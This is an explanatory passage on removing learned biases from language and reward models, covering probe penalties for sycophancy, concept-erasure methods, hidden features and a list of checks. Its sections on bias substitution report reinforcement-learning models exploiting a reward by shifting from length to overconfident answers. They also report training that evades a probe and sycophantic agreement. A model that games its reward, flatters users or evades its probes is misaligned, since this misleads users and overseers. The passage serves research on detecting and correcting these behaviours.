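A direction can also serve as a training signal. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations and subtracted its reading S from the reward R:

R' = R − λS

They used only 398 labelled examples. At first, they counted agreement with the user's opinion as sycophantic, but a probe trained on that alone would penalise any agreement, even that the earth is round. They therefore added questions with known answers, where a reply counted as sycophantic only if the user and the reply were both wrong. They set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward.

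For the test, a language model commented on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Sycophancy was measured as the difference between how often the feedback became more positive when the user liked the poem and how often it did when the user disliked it. When the original reward was used to choose the best of up to 32 comments, this difference grew with the number of comments, but it shrank when the penalty was added. This shows that the penalty improves selection, but Papadatos and Freedman didn't train a model on the new reward. Poems also have no correct verdict, so the test can't show whether the penalty also penalizes agreement with users who are right, the problem Fein and colleagues ran into.

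Training a model against a probe can make the probe's reading unreliable. In *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, Carneiro found that the reading fell by more than a standard deviation while judged sycophancy did not change significantly.

In a more recent paper, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) apply the correction while training the reward model. They train it so that its scores carry as much information as possible about human preferences and as little as possible about an unwanted attribute. Unlike a single projection, this also targets non-linear relations between the score and the attribute. They report success in reducing biases related to length, format and sycophancy. The method needs the attribute's value for each training answer, which a program can supply for length but not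 for most subtle features.

### Why not rebalance the data?

A developer with labels could use them to change the training data instead of the activations. Rebalancing gives rare combinations more weight, so that male nurses count as much as female ones. Group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ, max over g, of (average loss in group g)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and g for a group such as male nurses. In their standard forms, both methods require every training example to have a task label and a feature label.

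Last-layer retraining needs far fewer labels. The developer trains the network normally, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) explains that this works because the earlier layers usually learn the task's real features well enough despite the bias. In the made-up classifier, the activation already contains profession, so refitting only has to raise its weight from 1 to 10. Refitting on stored activations takes less than a minute.

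If a balanced set is available, last-layer retraining is the sensible first choice for a classifier or a reward model. On the nurse and professor classification task, ordinary training on balanced data did slightly better on the worst group than SHIFT with retraining. kh4dien and colleagues also concede that examples of good behaviour would probably correct emergent misalignment better than CAFT does.

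A direction is more useful when no balanced, labelled set is available, because the examples used to find it need no task labels and can come from unrelated text. Phrases like "She took" and "He took" can give a gender direction, while a balanced set of biographies has to include male nurses.

| Method | What it needs | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing or group-robust training | Task and feature labels on all training examples | A group is empty, or its labels are unreliable |
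| Last-layer retraining | Both labels on a small balanced set | Nobody can find or write enough rare examples |
| Projection during training | A few hundred contrast pairs, without task labels | The pairs don't isolate the feature |
| CAFT | A person's judgement of candidate directions | No candidate matches the feature |

As labelled examples become scarce, rebalancing is the first method to fail. If the data contain no male nurses, there are none to give more weight to. If 50 of 5,000 nurses are men, a labelling program that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the women will flag 40 men and about 25 women. Giving this flagged group half the total weight makes the nurses 31% male instead of 50%, so gender still predicts profession. A difference of means could compensate for the same random errors with about 2.7 times as many examples.

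Last-layer retraining with 50 examples per group needs only 200 biographies. But without a program to find the 50 male nurses, somebody has to read all 5,000 nurses' biographies.

For projection, the limit is the accuracy of the direction. Let s be the share of gender's length that remains after the projection. In the made-up classifier, what remains of gender has length 3s, and training will still use it. A male nurse then scores

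10 × (1 − 9s²) / (1 + 9s²)

The score is positive only if s is below one third. Under the earlier assumptions about noise, with 4,096 entries per activation and a correlation of 0.9 within each pair, this gives:

| Unpaired examples per class | Equivalent contrast pairs | Score of a male nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −6.0 |
| 500 | 50 | −1.2 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 4.8 |
| 8,000 | 800 | 8.3 |

In this example, 50 pairs are too few and 200 are enough. More pairs are needed if the unwanted feature is stronger relative to the task's features, or if the two halves of each pair have less in common.

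Some methods avoid feature labels by using the model's behaviour. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* gives more weight to held-out examples that the first model predicts poorly. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) uses no group labels and less than 3% of the held-out task labels, but performs nearly as well as retraining on a balanced set. Both methods still depend on examples that break the correlation.

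For grammatical features, the choice between retraining the last layer and estimating a direction depends on whether the contrast pairs have quality labels. Suppose a reward model scores passive answers too low. If someone rewrites answers of known quality from active to passive without changing their content, the new versions keep the same quality labels. The developer can use this balanced set to retrain the last layer or to estimate a direction, and keep whichever does better on new answers. Active and passive sentences from a linguist's collection have no quality labels, so they can only supply a direction. The developer could project it out just before the reward head and refit the head on the original preference data. Neither approach can separate the grammar of tense from its meaning, because changing the tense also changes when the event takes place.

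## Checking what the correction missed or damaged

Suppose a developer has projected the passive-voice direction out of a reward model, and active and passive versions of the same answers now get equal scores on average. The correction could have failed in other ways, each of which takes a different test to find. The model may still detect passives by other means. It may score content less accurately than before, or it may now rely more on another bias, such as length. The removed direction may also have contributed to behaviour the developer wanted to keep.

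### Traces that survive the edit

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the word vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" before the edit and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", then used a program to sort their edited vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the words' original leaning in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 such words also predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

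The edit had hardly changed the distances between words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which carry the same stereotype. A program trained on such vectors to screen CVs could still learn the stereotype. But the words in the test were extreme cases, so the figures probably overstate how much gender remains in an average word.

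Much of this residue was linear. The clustering program separates its two clusters with a flat boundary, so some linear classifier would also get 92.5% of those words right. LEACE removes linear traces of this kind, but its guarantee doesn't cover non-linear classifiers. Suppose one entry of the activation is 0 for every woman and either 1 or −1, equally often, for men. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but checking whether the entry is 0 still distinguishes them.

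Such a trace can't change the average scores of the two groups if the edited activations go straight to a reward head, but if the edit is in the middle of a network, later non-linear layers could still use it. A developer who edits there should train several kinds of non-linear classifier on the edited activations and judge the edit by the most accurate one.

Removing non-linear traces is harder than finding them, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes removal as largely an open problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested existing methods on biographies labelled by gender and on two sets of tweets labelled by race, as inferred from dialect. After the best method was applied, a classifier could still predict the label 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than guessing.

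Their own method, Obliviator, brought accuracy close to the level of guessing. It trains a series of small networks to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between smooth functions of the activation and smooth functions of the label. In the example with 0, 1 and −1, the entry itself has no covariance with gender but its square does, so HSIC detects the relation. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the activation and label are independent.

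Full erasure reduced accuracy on the main task more when the method had no task labels indicating what to preserve. It also reduced accuracy more when the sample was skewed, for instance when 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. People correcting a learned bias often have samples skewed in this way.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, worked out when erasure can be complete. An encoder e turns an activation x into a code z, and a decoder d has to rebuild x from z and the concept label c. Training minimises

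average of |x − d(z, c)|² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

The decoder receives the label c separately, so the code z doesn't need to contain it. If the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c, then z keeps as much information about x as any code independent of c can. The later layers of a trained model can't use z directly, but decoding every z with the same label would give them activations in the format they were trained on.

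The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. When gender and profession are correlated, no method can erase all information about one and keep all information about the other.

### Hidden below the threshold

A model can also stop reporting a feature while still computing most of what it needs to report it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, demonstrated this in very small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They trained the networks to stop reporting one feature, B, while still reporting the other 15. The output for B is

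max(0, u·h + b)

where h holds the four numbers and u the weights. The additive constant b is usually called a "bias", but it has nothing to do with a learned bias.

Suppose u·h + b is −0.2 when B is present and −0.6 when it is absent, so the output is 0 in both cases. Raising b by 0.5 changes the outputs to 0.3 and 0, which makes B detectable again. Samanta and colleagues restored b to its earlier value in networks whose encoder had stayed fixed. The probability of ranking a random input with B above a random one without it rose from 0.505 to 0.815, close to its original level of about 0.85. The recovery was only partial, because at a threshold with about 1% false alarms the output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

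A restoration test has to include inputs that lack the feature, because the output can rise even when the feature isn't back. Taking the absolute value of u·h + b also raised the output, but more for inputs without B (0.6 against 0.2 in the example), and the ranking probability fell to 0.159.

When the encoder could change as fast as the rest of the network during suppression, restoring b no longer helped, and a linear probe on the four numbers did little better than guessing. A probe built from decision trees still reached 0.722, although adding a little noise reduced that to chance. So information can remain in the network even when the output shows no sign of it and a linear probe fails to find it.

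These networks are tiny and their inputs artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in language models. Restoring b also requires a copy of its old value. The practical risk is that later fine-tuning shifts such a constant by accident, so it makes sense to repeat the test for the original bias after any further training.

### Losing part of the task

In many of these small networks, B pointed in the opposite direction to another feature, A. Projecting out B's direction more than doubled the error on A, and LEACE did almost as much damage. Features that correlate in the training data often overlap in the same way, though less completely.

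Suppose the unwanted concept lies along (1, 0) and the task along (0.8, 0.6). Projection sets the first entry to zero, which leaves (0, 0.6), or 60% of the task. A different linear map removes the concept and keeps the whole task:

(x₁, x₂) → (4/3 · x₂, x₂)

This map sends (1, 0) to zero and leaves (0.8, 0.6) unchanged, but it stretches any other variation in x₂, including noise, by a factor of 5/3. Samanta and colleagues prove that every linear map that removes one direction and preserves another stretches some vector by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. At a cosine of 0.99 the minimum factor is about 7, and at 1 no such map exists.

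Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, used this idea in SPLINCE, the successor to LEACE mentioned earlier, which they first called SPLICE. They look for the matrix P that changes activations least while satisfying two conditions:

P · Cov(h, concept) = 0

P · Cov(h, task) = Cov(h, task)

LEACE imposes only the first. In one test, Llama models continued sentences about people in various occupations with "he" or "she". The edit was meant to remove stereotypes, such as the idea that plumbers are men, and to keep facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" are multiplied when an occupation's stereotype or fact score rises by one unit. A value of 1 means the score has no influence.

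| Edit | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Plain projection | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three edits removed the stereotype about equally well and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept the most factual influence but increased it in one model and reduced it in the other, so preserving a covariance doesn't preserve behaviour exactly.

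SPLINCE needs task labels as well as concept labels, changes activations more than LEACE does, and sometimes fails in middle layers. Holstege and colleagues also prove that if the developer refits the last layer afterwards without a penalty on large weights, all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions, so choosing SPLINCE over another of these projections makes no difference.

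To check whether the correction had also removed task information, they measured accuracy on test data in which the task and the concept were uncorrelated. On data with the original correlation, a model that had lost task information could partly compensate by using what remained of the concept. Average accuracy can also hide a loss, as it did when Fein and colleagues' hedging edit weakened reward models' preference for direct correct answers.

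### When another bias takes over

Two biases in a reward model can keep each other in check. Suppose the score is the sum of quality, length and confidence:

| Answer | Quality | Length | Confidence | Score | Score without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, cautious and correct | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Short, confident and wrong | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Removing the length bias works as intended, and the wrong answer now wins because of its confidence.

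Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, looked for this effect while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward R:

R' = R − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions it answered in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

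Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to exploit the reward moved from length to confidence, which is plausible because removing hedges shortens an answer. But accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, and shorter answers may also have left less room for reasoning. The experiment is stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than that it did so by shifting the pressure to confidence.

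A fixed set of test answers can miss such harm because it may contain few of the answers that training will favour. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases that differ only in the model that developers start training from. All four give identical results on the fixed test, but after training, each falls into a different cell of this table:

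| | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rose | success | success with a side effect |
| Quality fell | overcorrection | substitution |

Telling them apart requires answers from models trained on the original reward and from models trained on the corrected one. A substitute that needs less compute is best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks the best of several answers to the same prompt.

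Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-N to test a published length correction by Huang and colleagues, which subtracts the estimated average score at each length. On a set of open-ended prompts, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Those figures pool the answers to all prompts, but best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now favoured short ones, and in three of these models the correlation was stronger than before the correction. The conference abstract of *Reward Bias Substitution* likewise reports that the bias returned in three of the four. On school maths, the correction left all five models favouring long answers, and one of them picked correct solutions 3.6 percentage points less often.

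Fein and colleagues' projection did better in the same kind of test, and quality rose for four of the five reward models. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed better quality after optimisation but didn't track a stated set of other biases.

Biases that correlate with the corrected one are the most worth tracking. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 chatbot replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were 125 characters shorter on average, so penalising length could encourage sycophancy. However, sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

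### Removing something the model needs

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 before and after alignment, the training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. When asked directly, the model endorsed 49.6% of racial stereotypes before alignment and 8.1% after. But when the model had to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", alignment raised the share of answers that gave "black" the negative word from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score 50%. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the aligned model gave the Black-associated name the negative word in only 38.5% of answers.

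Their explanation is that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" as colours in the pairing task, so it doesn't apply its safeguards against racism. To test this, they replaced the 8-billion-parameter version's activations for the two words with activations from the text "Race: black and white". Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and did little after layer 18.

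Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat the words as races lowered the figure to 42.4% and reduced directly stated bias. But the fine-tuned models failed to give a clear answer in 3.7% to 17.4% of cases, depending on which layers the researchers trained, up from 0.7% before fine-tuning.

Projecting out race in response to the 91.4% figure could therefore have increased the bias. The evidence covers one family of models and one pair of ambiguous words, and some of the pairings may be about colour rather than race, since many revolvers are black. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial.

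Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether an edit can remove a stereotype and leave knowledge about race and gender intact. They had Gemma-2-9B assign a race or gender to names, for which the dataset supplied a correct label, and to occupations, where any strong preference is a stereotype. They measured stereotyping of occupations as the distance from an even split. Then they switched off 100 sparse-autoencoder features per layer, chosen for their influence on the model's answers about names. For race, stereotyping fell by 34.2%, while accuracy on names fell by only 2.1%. For gender, stereotyping fell by 6.1% and accuracy rose slightly.

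Accuracy on names is an important control because an edit that made the model answer at random would also bring occupations closer to an even split. Another edit, for which Shan and Mueller chose features by how strongly they correlated with race in the occupation task, lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% and barely reduced stereotyping.

The method that worked for race failed for education. When the model had to say what degree each occupation requires, switching off the most influential features increased the bias by 75.5%, because the model then put far too much weight on a bachelor's degree whatever the occupation. Even for race, the bias fell only on average. The model stereotyped engineers and sheriffs less, but janitors and carpenters more.

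The two studies used different models and definitions of bias, but both suggest that the link between race and the stereotype is a better target than race itself. To check whether an edit has the wrong target, a developer can measure bias with both direct and indirect questions, test whether the model still recognises the feature where it should, and try strengthening the feature as well as removing it. Dialect may also be the wrong target. A reward model that can't recognise African American Language might treat its grammar as a series of mistakes, in which case projecting out the dialect direction would make the bias worse.

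### Six checks in order

The later checks take more work, and there is little point in running them if an earlier one fails.

1. Target behaviour: measure the bias in the model's answers as well as in its activations. Roger's gender direction affected pronoun predictions, but ablating it didn't consistently reduce bias on benchmarks. If the edit is in a middle layer, add non-linear probes.
2. Worst group: report accuracy separately for every combination of task label and feature, such as male nurses. This check needs the labelled examples that are hardest to find.
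3. Unrelated tasks: compare the edited model with the original and with one that has lost the same number of random directions. Include tasks that legitimately need the feature, such as choosing the right pronoun for a waitress.
4. Other biases: measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy before and after the edit, along with anything else known to correlate with the removed feature.
5. New data: repeat the first four checks on topics, genres and phrasings that played no part in estimating the direction or choosing its strength.
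6. Behaviour under optimisation: let the edited reward model pick the best of many answers and repeat the checks on its choices. If it will be used to train other models, do a short training run from at least two different starting models. Compare the spread of its scores with the original's too, since training usually penalises a model for drifting from its starting point, and halving every score has the same effect as doubling that penalty.
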